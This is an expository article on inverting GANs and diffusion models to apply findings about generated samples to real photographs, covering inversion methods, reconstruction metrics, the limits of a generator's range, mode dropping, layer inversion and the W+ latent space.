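# Limits of inverting generative models to explain real inputs

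## Latent codes, inversion and the step from samples to real inputs

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, to produce new examples of the same kind. Many image models turn a set of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. Inversion searches for a code from which the model would produce a given picture. People who edit photographs use inversion because a suitable change to the code can add a smile to a face or make it look older. Researchers who study how generative models work make most of their measurements while a model produces its own images, and they use inversion to try to apply the results to photographs.

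### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks that train against each other, a design that Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. The generator G receives a vector z of random numbers and outputs an image G(z). The discriminator D receives an image, sometimes from the training set and sometimes from the generator, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts D to answer correctly and G to make D answer wrongly:

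min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here E stands for an average, over real images x in the first term and over random codes z in the second. Goodfellow and colleagues prove that with unlimited capacity, at the optimum, the generator's images follow the same distribution as the training images and the discriminator D outputs one half for every image. Practical GANs fall short of this. The generator can map many codes to one image, a danger Goodfellow and colleagues already describe in their 2014 paper, or it can leave out part of the training distribution, which is called mode dropping.

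The code is usually far smaller than the image. One early generator turned 100 numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which is 12,288 values. The range of such a generator, meaning the set of all images it can output, is a tiny fraction of all possible images, so a given photograph may lie outside it. GANs also have no formula for the probability of a particular image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) classes them as implicit models, which define a distribution only through a procedure for sampling from it.

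### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε in a proportion set by the step number t:

xₜ = √αₜ · x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) · ε

The network takes xₜ and t as input and predicts ε. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step, with up to a thousand steps in the early models.

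In the original method, DDPM, every step also adds fresh random noise, so the same starting point can lead to different images. A model sampled this way therefore has no single latent space, as *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) points out. Song, Meng and Ermon made inversion practical in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) by keeping the trained network and setting the fresh noise to zero. Their main aim was speed, and their sampler, DDIM, produced good images 10 to 50 times faster. It also made sampling deterministic, so the starting noise determines the image and can serve as its latent code. The entire denoising run then acts as the generator G, and the code is as large as the image, whereas a GAN's code is a short vector.

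In text-to-image systems such as Stable Diffusion, the image depends on the text prompt as well as the starting noise, because the prompt steers each denoising step. These systems denoise a compressed version of the image, which another network then expands into pixels.

### Why researchers study samples

Interpretability researchers try to find out what the parts of a trained network do. With a classifier, a network that assigns labels to images, they can feed in any photograph and record the activations, the numbers that each layer computes. A GAN's generator takes a code as input instead of a photograph, and computes activations only while turning that code into an image. Researchers who want to connect these activations with image content therefore need images whose codes they know. Samples, the images a model produces from randomly drawn codes, meet that need and are very easy to make.

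In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) split a generator in two at one of its layers. The first part turns the code z into activations, r = h(z), and the second turns the activations into an image, x = f(r). For each unit (one channel of the layer), they compared the regions where it was strongly active with the regions where a segmentation program, which labels the objects in an image, found a given kind of object. The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area they cover together, with both areas averaged over random codes. In a generator of dining rooms, one unit scored 0.34 for tables over a sample of 1,000 images, and the tables it picked out differed in colour, material and viewpoint. When the researchers set selected units to zero in a generator of church scenes, trees disappeared from the images while the buildings stayed. Both measurements are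 averages over z and use only generated images, so they describe how the generator behaves on its own output.

Work on diffusion models also relies on generated images. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) generated 50,000 training images and 2,500 validation images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, as earlier studies of this kind had done. They recorded the activations of one layer at six points in each 50-step run and used them to train a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a few active features at a time. They study the sequence of activations over a run, which a photograph doesn't have. A researcher can add noise to a photograph and feed the result to the denoising network, but the activations then come from a noisy picture, not from a run that ends in the photograph.

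### What inversion asks for

According to Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *GAN Inversion*, changes to the latent code can manipulate only generated images, because a GAN has no means of inferring a code from an image. Inversion supplies that means. For a generator G and an image x it seeks

z* = argmin over z of L(G(z), x)

that is, the code z* whose output differs least from x, where the loss L measures the difference. The image G(z*) is the reconstruction. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Inversion*, apply one general definition of this form to GANs and diffusion models alike. For a diffusion model z is the starting noise, and practitioners commonly estimate it by running the deterministic sampler backwards, from image to noise, a procedure called DDIM inversion.

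The formula defines the best available code, which may still reconstruct the image poorly. When it does, either the generator cannot produce the image or the search missed the right code, which happens easily because the loss has many local minima. Even a perfect reconstruction may not identify a unique code, because a deterministic generator can produce the same image from several codes, particularly if it has collapsed, as Creswell and Bharath (2016) observed in *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network*. For diffusion models, Zeng, Suganuma and Okatani (2026) found in *Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* that existing methods reconstruct images reasonably well but consistently fail to recover the noise that produced them.

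Xia and colleagues say that a recovered code should reproduce the image faithfully and be useful for further tasks, especially editing. Editability usually means how well a change to the code produces the intended change in the image. It is harder to measure than faithfulness, and most attempts to measure it have focused on faces.

### Three ways to invert a GAN

All three approaches appear in *Generative Visual Manipulation on the Natural Image Manifold* (Zhu, Krähenbühl and colleagues, 2016), a paper on building a photo editor. The first is gradient descent on the code, with the generator held fixed. The program starts from some code, generates an image and computes the loss. It then passes the error back through the generator to find how each number in the code should change to reduce the loss, updates the code and repeats. Descent suited the problem in principle, but the result depended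 heavily on the starting point, and a stable reconstruction required more than 100 random starts.

They therefore trained an encoder, a second network that predicts the code from the image in a single pass. Its training objective is the same loss, summed over many photographs, again with the generator held fixed. Their third method uses the encoder's prediction as the starting point for descent. They tested each method on 500 images per category, with a loss that combined raw pixel differences and differences in the features of an image-recognition network:

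| Average reconstruction error (lower is better) | Shoes | Churches | Natural scenes | Handbags | Shirts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on the code | 0.155 | 0.319 | 0.176 | 0.299 | 0.284 |
| Trained encoder | 0.210 | 0.338 | 0.198 | 0.302 | 0.265 |
| Encoder, then descent | 0.140 | 0.250 | 0.145 | 0.242 | 0.184 |

The combination performed best in every category, but the generator's training data mattered more than the search method. When Zhu and colleagues used the generator trained on shoes to reconstruct other products, the error rose from 0.140 to 0.398 for handbags and 0.451 for shirts.

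Even the better reconstructions usually lost fine detail, so the editor estimated how an edit moved and recoloured the parts of the generated image, then applied the same changes to the original photograph. This workaround is suitable for editing, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how the model represents the photograph, because they have only the reconstruction to study.

Creswell and Bharath's paper appeared two months later and named the task "inversion". They used descent alone, on generators of handwritten digits and characters, and also asked whether the recovered code resembles the codes the generator was trained on, which the error table does not measure. For a generator trained on codes drawn uniformly from an interval, they clipped each number back into that interval after every update. For one trained on normally distributed codes, they penalised codes whose mean and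 spread did not match that distribution. Neither constraint improved the reconstructions. For characters from alphabets absent from the training data, clipping raised the average pixel error from 0.023 to 0.045. Creswell and Bharath welcomed the general result because it meant inversion did not require knowing the code distribution. The result also suggests that the unconstrained search was finding its better matches outside the region the training codes came from.

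In the extended version, Creswell and Bharath (2018) kept a constraint because it helped reconstructions of shoes look like shoes. This time the penalty favoured codes with a high probability density, but such a code need not look like a random draw. A vector of a hundred independent draws from a standard normal distribution almost always has a length between 8 and 12, while the density is highest at the zero vector, which no random draw resembles. The penalty therefore pulls the code towards zero, and only the reconstruction term counteracts this.

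The 2018 paper also argues that the choice of method should depend on the purpose. If no code reproduces some feature of an image, the failure may show what the generator has not learned. In one example, a pair of red shoes was reconstructed without laces. An encoder makes such failures harder to interpret, because it can overfit to its training images and add failures of its own. Creswell and Bharath criticise an earlier encoder study for demonstrating inversion on synthesised images instead of real test photographs. They also object to a loss like that of Zhu and colleagues, because features from another network bring outside information into what should be a test of the generator. Their case for descent is persuasive but incomplete, because descent can stop at a poor local minimum, so missing laces do not prove that the generator cannot produce them.

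Later work has refined these methods, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy remains. Encoders are fast, though Xia and colleagues note that they sometimes fail to preserve a person's identity. Optimisation is more accurate but much slower. Chen and colleagues report that researchers have gradually turned away from pure optimisation, and that interest in GAN inversion overall has declined each year as diffusion models have become dominant.

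### Measuring a reconstruction

Xia and colleagues describe three measures that recur in this literature. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares two images pixel by pixel. It is the ratio of the square of the largest possible pixel value to the average squared difference between the images, expressed in decibels. A higher PSNR means a closer match, and each increase of 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in squared error. For images with brightness values from 0 to 255, a PSNR of 20 decibels corresponds to a typical error of about 25 levels per pixel, 30 decibels to about 8, and 40 decibels to between 2 and 3. PSNR doesn't account for where the errors fall, so a small error spread evenly over the image can score the same as a missing earring.

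LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) better reflects how alike two images look. It passes both images through a network trained to recognise objects and measures how much the network's internal responses differ. A lower score means the images are more similar.

FID, the Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of images, usually one real and one generated. A recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and FID measures how far apart the two sets of features are, based on their averages and spread. A low FID indicates that a generator's output resembles the training data as a whole, but it does not establish that the generator can reproduce any particular photograph.

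All three compare images. None of them measures anything about the code.

### From a sample to a photograph

Suppose a researcher has found, on samples, that certain units in a generator produce trees. She inverts a photograph of a churchyard, sees the same units active, and concludes that the model represents the trees in the photograph through those units. Papers usually leave the reasoning behind such a conclusion implicit. Reconstructed from what the conclusion requires, it has four premises:

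1. Some code reproduces the photograph x closely.
2. The recovered code lies in the region where the researcher established the finding.
3. The unaltered generator does the reproducing.
4. If the claim concerns another model, that model treats the reconstruction as it treats x.

Premise 1 fails if, for instance, a wedding party stands in front of the church and the generator has never learned to draw people. The reconstruction shows shrubs where the guests stood, so whatever the researcher reads from the activations at that spot applies to shrubs rather than to the guests.

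Premise 2 can fail without any visible sign in the reconstruction. For example, an unconstrained search might find a code that reproduces a face perfectly but is far from any code that random sampling would produce. A change to the code that adds a smile to sampled faces could then smear the mouth when applied to this code.

Premise 3 may fail when an engineer trains the generator further on a single photograph that it could not reproduce well. The generator then matches the photograph closely, but it is a different network, and a unit that drew trees before the extra training may now do something else.

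Premise 4 matters when the generator is used only to study something else. Suppose a researcher wants to explain why a classifier finds disease in a chest X-ray. She inverts the X-ray to get a latent code, which she plans to vary until the diagnosis changes. A radiologist can't tell the reconstruction from the original, but it has lost a faint grain that the classifier relied on, so the classifier's answer changes before she varies the code.

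Methods that satisfy premise 1 can weaken premises 2 and 3. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, first converts z into an intermediate code w and feeds that same w to every layer of the generator. Inversion finds a closer match if each layer can have its own w, which gives an extended latent space known as W+. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (2019) warns that this also makes it possible to fit "arbitrary images that should have no latent representation", and its own method stays within the original space, where codes correspond to images the generator could have produced. A close match from an extended code is therefore weak evidence that the generator, used as it was trained, would ever have produced the photograph. PSNR and LPIPS don't detect this problem because they measure only how close the match is.

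## Images a GAN cannot produce

A photograph has an exact latent code only if it lies in the generator's range. Training fixes the range, so a better search can't enlarge it. Premise 1 requires only a close reconstruction, so it depends on how far photographs lie from the range and what their reconstructions lose.

### The dimension of the range

Progressive GAN, an early generator of convincing high-resolution faces, takes 512 random numbers and outputs an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or 3,145,728 colour values. If one input varies while the rest stay fixed, the output traces a curve through the space of all possible images, and if two vary, it traces a surface. With all 512 varying, the generator's range, meaning the set of images it can produce, has at most 512 dimensions in a space of more than three million. The range therefore has zero volume in that space, or "measure zero" in mathematical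 terms, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area.

This argument needs a proof, because some continuous functions turn a line into a filled square. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) gives one for neural networks built from affine maps (multiplication by a matrix, then addition of a constant vector) and the usual nonlinearities, applied to each number separately. The outputs of such a network lie in a countable union of manifolds (smooth curved surfaces), none with more dimensions than the input. If the input has fewer dimensions than the image, the range therefore has measure zero.

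*Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training* (2020) concludes that, with probability 1, the generator assigns a natural image a probability density of zero. This assumes that photographs spread over many dimensions, which is reasonable because camera noise slightly changes every pixel. StyleGAN's generator has more inputs to count because it also receives noise maps, which are grids of random numbers that vary fine detail. At full resolution, StyleGAN2 has 17 noise maps containing about 2.8 million numbers in total. The output contains more numbers than this, so the conclusion still holds.

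A set of measure zero can still come close to points outside it. The fractions, for example, have total length zero on the number line, but every number has a fraction within any distance of it, however small. Arjovsky and Bottou point out that real and generated images could likewise lie arbitrarily close together without coinciding.

Several theorems confirm that a low-dimensional range can come close to every point in a higher-dimensional set. Perekrestenko, Eberhard and Bölcskei (2021), in *High-Dimensional Distribution Generation Through Deep Neural Networks*, show that deep networks can turn a single random number into an approximation of any bounded distribution, with an error that shrinks towards zero as the network gets deeper. The output is a curve that winds more and more densely through the space. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models*, show that a generator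 with fewer than d inputs can come within any chosen distance of data that vary in d independent ways, but the number of neurons in their construction grows super-exponentially as that distance shrinks.

The measure of closeness also matters. *On the capacity of deep generative networks for approximating distributions* (Yang, Li and Wang, 2021) proves a similar positive result for the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. But for f-divergences, which compare the probabilities of the two distributions point by point, the paper proves that the generator needs at least as many inputs as the data have intrinsic dimensions. A generator can therefore produce many near matches even when exact matches are almost impossible.

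It is also not clear that 512 inputs are too few. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many independent ways the images in common datasets vary, and found the number very low compared with the number of pixels (*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*). But the approximation theorems only establish that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, so how far a photograph lies from the range of an actual generator has to be measured.

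### A missing code or a failed search

Measuring that distance requires a search, and the search can fail. Consider a generator with one input and two outputs, G(z) = (z, z²). Its range is a parabola. Let the target "image" be the point (1, 2), which lies off the parabola. The squared distance between output and target is

L(z) = (z − 1)² + (z² − 2)²

and its slope is

L′(z) = 4z³ − 6z − 2 = 2(z + 1)(2z² − 2z − 1)

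The slope is zero at z = −1, z ≈ −0.37 and z ≈ 1.37. The best code is 1.37, where the output (1.37, 1.87) is 0.39 from the target. A second, much worse minimum is at z = −1, where the output (−1, 1) is 2.24 from the target. The local maximum between them is at −0.37, so gradient descent with small steps from any start below −0.37 stops at −1. If the starting codes come from a standard normal distribution, about 36% of them end there.

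The generator accounts for only 0.39 of the 2.24 error, and the search accounts for the rest. Someone who sees only the poor reconstruction can't tell how much of the error comes from each, and might conclude that the generator can't produce anything near (1, 2).

Repeating the search from new starting points makes success more likely. In the toy example, ten independent starts would all fail about once in 30,000 attempts. Webster, Rabin and colleagues found a similar effect in real generators in *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (2019). They counted a search as successful if the mean squared error fell below 0.1, which corresponded to a plausible image. For one GAN trained on celebrity faces, a single start succeeded on 68% of training photographs and 67% of held-out ones. With ten restarts, the rates rose to 98% and 99%, so nearly all the failures were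 due to the starting point.

Restarting the search doesn't always solve the problem. Webster and colleagues also tried a Progressive GAN trained on bedrooms, and their search did not exactly recover any of the network's own samples. Every such sample has a code, so the search alone caused these failures. The researchers left networks like this out of their analysis because errors on photographs would have been impossible to interpret.

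There is probably no fast, general way to determine whether a generative network can produce a given image exactly. In *Inverting Deep Generative models, One layer at a time*, Lei, Jalal and colleagues (2019) studied networks that use ReLU, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero. For a single layer, linear programming, a standard method, finds an exact code whenever one exists. For a four-layer network with only two outputs, they proved that deciding whether an exact code exists is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every problem of that kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists expect that none will.

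This result concerns the worst case, and ordinary cases can be easier. If every layer is at least 2.1 times as wide as the one before and the weights are random, Lei and colleagues' method recovers the code exactly, with high probability and in a reasonable time. For gradient descent, *Global Guarantees for Enforcing Deep Generative Priors by Empirical Risk* (2017) proves that random networks with sufficiently expanding layers have a downhill direction at every point outside two small neighbourhoods. *Signal Recovery with Non-Expansive Generative Network Priors* (2022) extends the guarantee to random networks in which some layers shrink. Requiring random weights is a severe restriction. *Theoretical Perspectives on Deep Learning Methods in Inverse Problems* (2022) notes that such a network would not produce meaningful signals, although some trained networks have weights with similar statistics.

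Aberdam, Simon and Elad (2020) dropped that restriction in *When and How Can Deep Generative Models be Inverted?* Their conditions apply to trained networks and concern how many units in each layer are active (non-zero) for a given image. Roughly, the number of active units must at least double from one layer to the next. The image then has only one code that satisfies the conditions, whatever method finds it.

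But all these recovery guarantees assume an image that the generator produced, in some cases with a limited amount of noise added. Even limited noise can make the recovered code less accurate, and the bound that Lei and colleagues give for this error is multiplied by a constant at every layer. A photograph of a wedding party outside a church differs from a generated church by more than a little noise. The theory can help explain why a search works on generated samples, but it doesn't establish whether a failed search on a photograph means that no code exists.

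### Objects missing from the samples

Without any search, one can get some evidence of what a generator leaves out by comparing the contents of many generated images with those of the training photographs. Large differences are a sign of mode dropping.

Arjovsky and Bottou explain why GANs might be prone to mode dropping. Maximum likelihood, the traditional training method, penalises a model extremely heavily for giving real images almost no probability. With an ideal discriminator, the original GAN objective instead minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which never exceeds log 2, so the penalty for leaving out part of the data is limited.

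Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, looked for dropped modes by counting objects. They took 10,000 generated images and 10,000 photographs, and ran a segmentation network that assigned every pixel to one of 336 object classes. For each class they recorded the average area it covered, and how the areas of different classes varied together. They summarised the difference between the two collections in one number, the Fréchet segmentation distance:

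FSD = ‖μg − μt‖² + Tr(Σg + Σt − 2(ΣgΣt)^½)

μg and μt are the average areas in the generated images and the training photographs, Σg and Σt are the corresponding covariance matrices, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. This is the FID formula with object areas in place of a recognition network's features.

The distance was 428.4 for WGAN-GP, 85.2 for Progressive GAN and 22.6 for StyleGAN, all trained on the same collection of bedroom photographs. Two random samples of real bedroom photographs differed by 5.57, which gives an idea of the noise in the measurement. Even the smallest of the three distances, StyleGAN's, was about four times that.

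WGAN-GP produced too few beds, curtains and cushions. StyleGAN matched the photographs on all three but still produced too few doors, wardrobes and people. A Progressive GAN trained on churches fell short on people, cars and fences. Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because people are more common than fountains in the church photographs, yet the generator fell short on people rather than fountains.

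The segmentation network may fail to recognise a badly drawn person and label the pixels as something else, so a low count could mean that the generator draws people poorly rather than leaving them out. The method also measures how often objects appear, while premise 1 is about what the generator can produce. If people appear in one sample out of a thousand, the generator under-represents them, but some codes do produce them.

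More recently, Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to text-to-image diffusion models, without a fixed list of objects, in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*. They prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1, PixArt and Kandinsky with the captions of 10,000 images from LAION-5B, a huge collection gathered from the web. They then passed these images and the generated ones through DINOv2, an image network trained without labels, and used a sparse autoencoder to break its features down into 32,000 concepts. Each concept received a score between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means it is equally prominent in both sets. They called concepts that scored below 0.1 suppressed and those above 0.9 exaggerated.

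All four models suppressed concepts more often than they exaggerated them. The suppressed concepts included bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, while the exaggerated ones included palm trees and wooden backgrounds. Scores for the two Stable Diffusion models correlated at 0.82, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 correlated at only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky, so many of the gaps are specific to particular models. Rare concepts tended to show larger discrepancies, in contrast to the church generator's omission of people.

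These four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and current systems may not have the same omissions. The prompts were also web captions, which often leave out much of what an image contains, and Bohacek and colleagues attribute some of the largest differences to these incomplete captions. If a caption doesn't mention a bird feeder, its absence from the generated image is weak evidence that the model can't draw one.

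### Layer inversion

Finding out how a generator fails on a particular photograph requires inversion. Creswell and Bharath had already used failed reconstructions to diagnose generators. One of their generators of handwritten characters produced samples that looked varied, but it could only partly reconstruct characters from new alphabets, and Creswell and Bharath concluded that it had overfitted. Their networks were small, however, and Bau and colleagues found that existing methods could not invert the 15-layer Progressive GAN well enough to support such conclusions.

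They replaced the problem with an easier one, splitting the generator in two as in *GAN Dissection* and inverting only the later part, G_f, which turns activations r into the image. Every image that G can produce is also an image that G_f can produce, because G_f only has to receive the activations that the early layers would have passed on. In symbols,

range(G) ⊂ range(G_f)

If no r makes G_f produce a photograph, no code z makes G produce it either, so layer inversion can show that a generator is unable to produce an image. A good reconstruction does not show that the generator can produce the image, because G_f may produce it from activations that the early layers never output.

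The procedure starts with an encoder, which they trained in pieces. For each layer they trained a small network to recover the layer's input from its output, using activations computed from random codes. They then joined the pieces into an encoder E for the whole generator and trained it a little further. Given a photograph x, the encoder supplies a first guess at the code, z₀ = E(x). The program runs z₀ through the early layers, adds a small adjustment δᵢ to the output of each, and searches for the adjustments that minimise

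ℓ(x, G_f(r)) + λ · Σ‖δᵢ‖²

The first term is a reconstruction loss like that of Zhu and colleagues. The second penalises large adjustments, which keeps r close to activations the generator might plausibly compute.

Bau and colleagues compared this method with five alternatives on 100 samples from the church generator, for which they knew the true codes:

| Method | Result on samples |
|---|---|
| (a) Gradient descent on z | Neither the code nor the image is accurate |
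| (b) Encoder trained as a single network | Marginally better than (a), still poor |
| (c) Method (b), then descent on z | Slightly better again, far from satisfactory |
| (d) Encoder trained layer by layer | Better than (a) to (c), but the code is inaccurate |
| (e) Method (d), then descent on z | Marginally better than (d), with visible differences |
| (f) Method (d), then search over adjusted activations | Nearly perfect image and activations, accuracy above 99% |

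Method (c) is the combination that worked best for Zhu and colleagues on their much smaller generators. Method (d) produced inaccurate codes, but the fourth-layer activations computed from them had a 95.5% correlation with the true ones. A wrong code may therefore be acceptable for studying the units of that layer, at least for samples, where the true values are available for comparison.

Method (f)'s reconstructions of church photographs left out large human figures and the parallel lines of a fence. The generator omitted these objects entirely rather than distorting them or rendering them as noise. This answers the worry about the segmentation counts, at least for the examples shown, because a badly drawn person would have been visible. A reconstruction can therefore look entirely convincing until it is compared with the photograph.

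Given a photograph of a dining table with a white tablecloth, the bedroom generator produced something like a bed with a white sheet. It also reconstructed outdoor scenes badly. The church generator made indoor scenes resemble outdoor ones. Even with photographs of churches, it sometimes preserved the overall shape of a building but lost its architectural style.

Since method (f) can reconstruct an image better than the full generator can, Bau and colleagues suggest using (d) and (e) alongside it. Both end with an actual code z, so the generator can produce whatever appears in their reconstructions. If an object is missing even under (f), the generator probably cannot produce it. If an object appears under (f) but not under (e), these methods don't show whether the generator can produce it.

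### Whether success on samples carries over

Whether "probably" is justified in that argument depends on the quality of the search. Bau and colleagues reason that method (f) reconstructs samples so precisely that the search is unlikely to cause a large error on a photograph. This assumes that a property measured on samples also holds for photographs. Inversion is supposed to justify steps from samples to photographs, so an argument that relies on inversion can't simply assume one.

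The toy generator shows how the step can fail. If the target is the best reconstruction from before, G(1.37), some code reproduces it exactly because it is a sample. The loss then has a single minimum, and descent finds it from every starting point. If the target moves by 0.39, back to (1, 2), 36% of random starts fail again. A researcher who tested the search on G(1.37) would see it succeed every time and then trust it on a nearby target where it often fails.

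Layer inversion could also mistake an image that G_f can produce for an omission. The encoder learned only from samples, so its first guess may be poor for a photograph full of wedding guests, which is unlike anything in its training data. The penalty then keeps the search near that guess. The argument from range(G) ⊂ range(G_f), however, requires that no activations produce the photograph, including distant ones that the search never reaches. Weakening the penalty would widen the search but also admit activations that the early layers could never compute.

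Other evidence supports Bau and colleagues. Segmentation counts, which involve no inversion, also show that people and fences are scarce in the church generator's samples. It would be a strange coincidence if the search failed on just those objects. Webster and colleagues' success rates also suggest that searches often perform similarly on generated samples and real photographs. For their Progressive GAN of faces, a search from a single start succeeded on 95% of samples and 96% of held-out photographs. For an older type of generator, however, the rates were 100% and 82%, and those figures don't show whether the other 18% of photographs were outside the generator's range or the search failed to find them.

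The evidence that a GAN cannot produce an object is therefore strong for whole classes of object that are also scarce in its samples. It is weaker for a single object in a single photograph, such as an unusual window, because there is no count to check it against. A stricter test of the search would be to paste a person from a photograph into a generated church whose code is known. That code reproduces everything except the person, so the search should find a match at least as good. A worse match would show that the search can fail on an image outside the generator's range, which would make its failures on photographs hard to interpret. A match at least as good would be better evidence that the search is reliable than a test on unaltered samples can give.

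### The same search on samples and photographs

*Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, which introduced StyleGAN2, compares real and generated images directly by running the same search on both and measuring the difference in error. The purpose was to find out whether one could trace a generated image to the network that made it by checking whether that network has a code for it.

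Their search starts from the average of the intermediate codes w for 10,000 random inputs and runs for 1,000 steps. During the first 750, it adds decreasing amounts of random noise to w to explore more of the space. It minimises the LPIPS distance between the target and the output, and it stays within the original code space instead of W+. It also adjusts the noise maps, which hold enough numbers to store a picture of the target. This happened when the researchers left the maps unconstrained, so they added a penalty to keep neighbouring values in each map uncorrelated, as in real noise.

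StyleGAN2 reproduced its own samples almost perfectly when they were projected into its latent space, but photographs from its training set came back with clear differences. The distances between the originals and their reconstructions separated samples from photographs so well that a generated image could be attributed to its source almost without ambiguity. Some detectors of diffusion images rely on a similar gap.

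The same search worked less well on the original StyleGAN. It often found a reasonably close match for a sample, but the two images differed, particularly in the background. Every sample has a code that produces it, so the researchers concluded that the mapping from codes to images was too complex for the search to succeed reliably. In StyleGAN2 they had added a training penalty that encourages a fixed-size step in w to change the image by a fixed amount, which made the generator much easier to invert. Errors on photographs are therefore much better evidence about the range of StyleGAN2 than about the range of the original. The objection above still applies, because the search has been shown to work only on samples.

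The figures from Webster and colleagues add something that the StyleGAN2 test lacks, a comparison between photographs that the generator trained on and photographs that it did not. These are median squared errors for generators of celebrity faces, from a search without restarts:

| Generator | Own samples | Training photographs | Held-out photographs | Slightly distorted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
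| DCGAN | 0.0037 | 0.0495 | 0.0504 | 0.0569 |
| Residual-network GAN | 0.0177 | 0.0340 | 0.0343 | 0.0463 |
| Progressive GAN | 0.0178 | 0.0331 | 0.0339 | 0.0465 |
| GLO | 0.0004 | 0.0043 | 0.0044 | 0.0044 |

For the three GANs, the error is about two to thirteen times as high for photographs as for the GANs' own samples. It is hardly lower for training photographs than for held-out ones, and the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Novelty therefore doesn't explain the higher error on photographs, since these generators also fail to reproduce the images they were trained on.

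Generative latent optimisation (GLO), which is not a GAN, assigns a fixed random code to each training photograph and trains the generator to reproduce the photograph from that code. Its errors on photographs are about an eighth of Progressive GAN's, so by premise 1 alone it would be the better choice. But it reconstructs distorted photographs just as closely as undistorted ones, whereas the GANs' errors are higher on distorted ones. Its range includes warped faces as readily as natural ones, so a close reconstruction is easier to obtain and is weaker evidence that the generator has captured what real faces look like.

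## Exact reconstruction through enlarged latent spaces and altered generators

When the search stays within StyleGAN2's original code space, the reconstructed photographs have clear errors. People who edit photographs need a closer match, so they either give the search more numbers to adjust or change the generator until it produces the photograph. Either approach can satisfy premise 1, but the first puts premise 2 at risk and the second gives up premise 3.

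### Z, W and W+

StyleGAN's random input codes z form the space Z. An eight-layer mapping network turns each z into an intermediate code w, and these intermediate codes form the space W. Both z and w have 512 numbers. A generator that produces 1,024 × 1,024 pixel images has 18 layers that take w as an input. In the larger space W+, each of these layers can have its own vector, so the code grows from 512 numbers to 18 × 512 = 9,216.

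That is still far fewer than the image's three million colour values, so exact matches remain unlikely, but close ones become much easier to find.

*Designing an Encoder for StyleGAN Image Manipulation* (Tov, Alaluf and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways in which a code in W+ can differ from the training codes. The code's 18 vectors can differ from one another, and each vector can be one that the mapping network would never output. For example, a code could combine ordinary vectors from 18 different faces, or repeat one very unusual vector 18 times. A search that minimises only the reconstruction error can produce both differences at once.

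### The toy generator with more freedom

The toy generator G(z) = (z, z²) shows what the extra freedom costs. Its range is a parabola, and the closest it comes to the target (1, 2) is 0.39. Suppose that each coordinate now has its own code, as each layer does in W+:

G⁺(a, b) = (a, b²)

G⁺ produces (1, 2) exactly from the codes a = 1 and b = √2 ≈ 1.41. Changing the original generator's formula to (z, 2z²) also produces it, from the code z = 1. Neither result shows that the original generator can produce (1, 2), and it can't. G⁺ can produce every point whose second coordinate is zero or more, so the fact that it produces this one is almost no evidence about the parabola.

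Findings made on samples from the original generator may also stop holding, because the same edit can have a different effect on an exact reconstruction made with separate codes or a changed formula. In the original generator, raising the code from 1 to 2 raises the second coordinate by 3, from 1 to 4. With separate codes, adding 1 to both moves the exactly reconstructed output from (1, 2) to (2, 5.83), so the second coordinate rises by 3.83. With the changed formula, which also reconstructs (1, 2) exactly, raising the code from 1 to 2 raises the second coordinate by 6.

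### Cars and cats from a model of faces

Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019), in *Image2StyleGAN*, tested what range of images a generator can reproduce from W+. They used a StyleGAN trained only on human faces and ran 5,000 steps of gradient descent for each image, with a loss like that of Zhu and colleagues. Searching in W did not give reasonable results. In W+, the face model reproduced faces very well and also produced recognisable cats, dogs, paintings and cars.

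They had 25 test images, five of each kind. For each kind they reported the average final loss and the average distance between the recovered code and the code of the average face. These are the figures for searches that started from the average face:

| Images | Final loss | Distance from the average face |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 0.309 | 30.67 |
| Cats | 0.752 | 70.86 |
| Dogs | 0.922 | 74.78 |
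| Cars | 1.390 | 82.53 |
| Paintings | 3.530 | 103.61 |

The codes of cats and cars are more than twice as far from the average face as those of faces. The images can be ranked by these distances, but the distances don't give a cutoff for typical codes. The loss is a poor guide to what the generator has learned. The cars had a lower loss than the paintings, although Abdal and colleagues chose the paintings for sharing the overall structure of a face and the cars for lacking it.

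A generator can reconstruct an image with low loss even when the image is not a realistic face. When Abdal and colleagues removed the eyes and mouth from a face, the loss rose only slightly, from 0.204 to 0.233, while the distance from the average face rose from 29.19 to 39.62. The generator reproduced the damage instead of filling in the missing features. But a complete face shifted 140 pixels to the right had a loss of 0.782, slightly higher than the average for cat images.

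Some of the error comes from the search. Abdal and colleagues fed each reconstruction back in as a new target and repeated this seven times. Every target after the first was certain to have a code in W+, but the images still lost detail each round.

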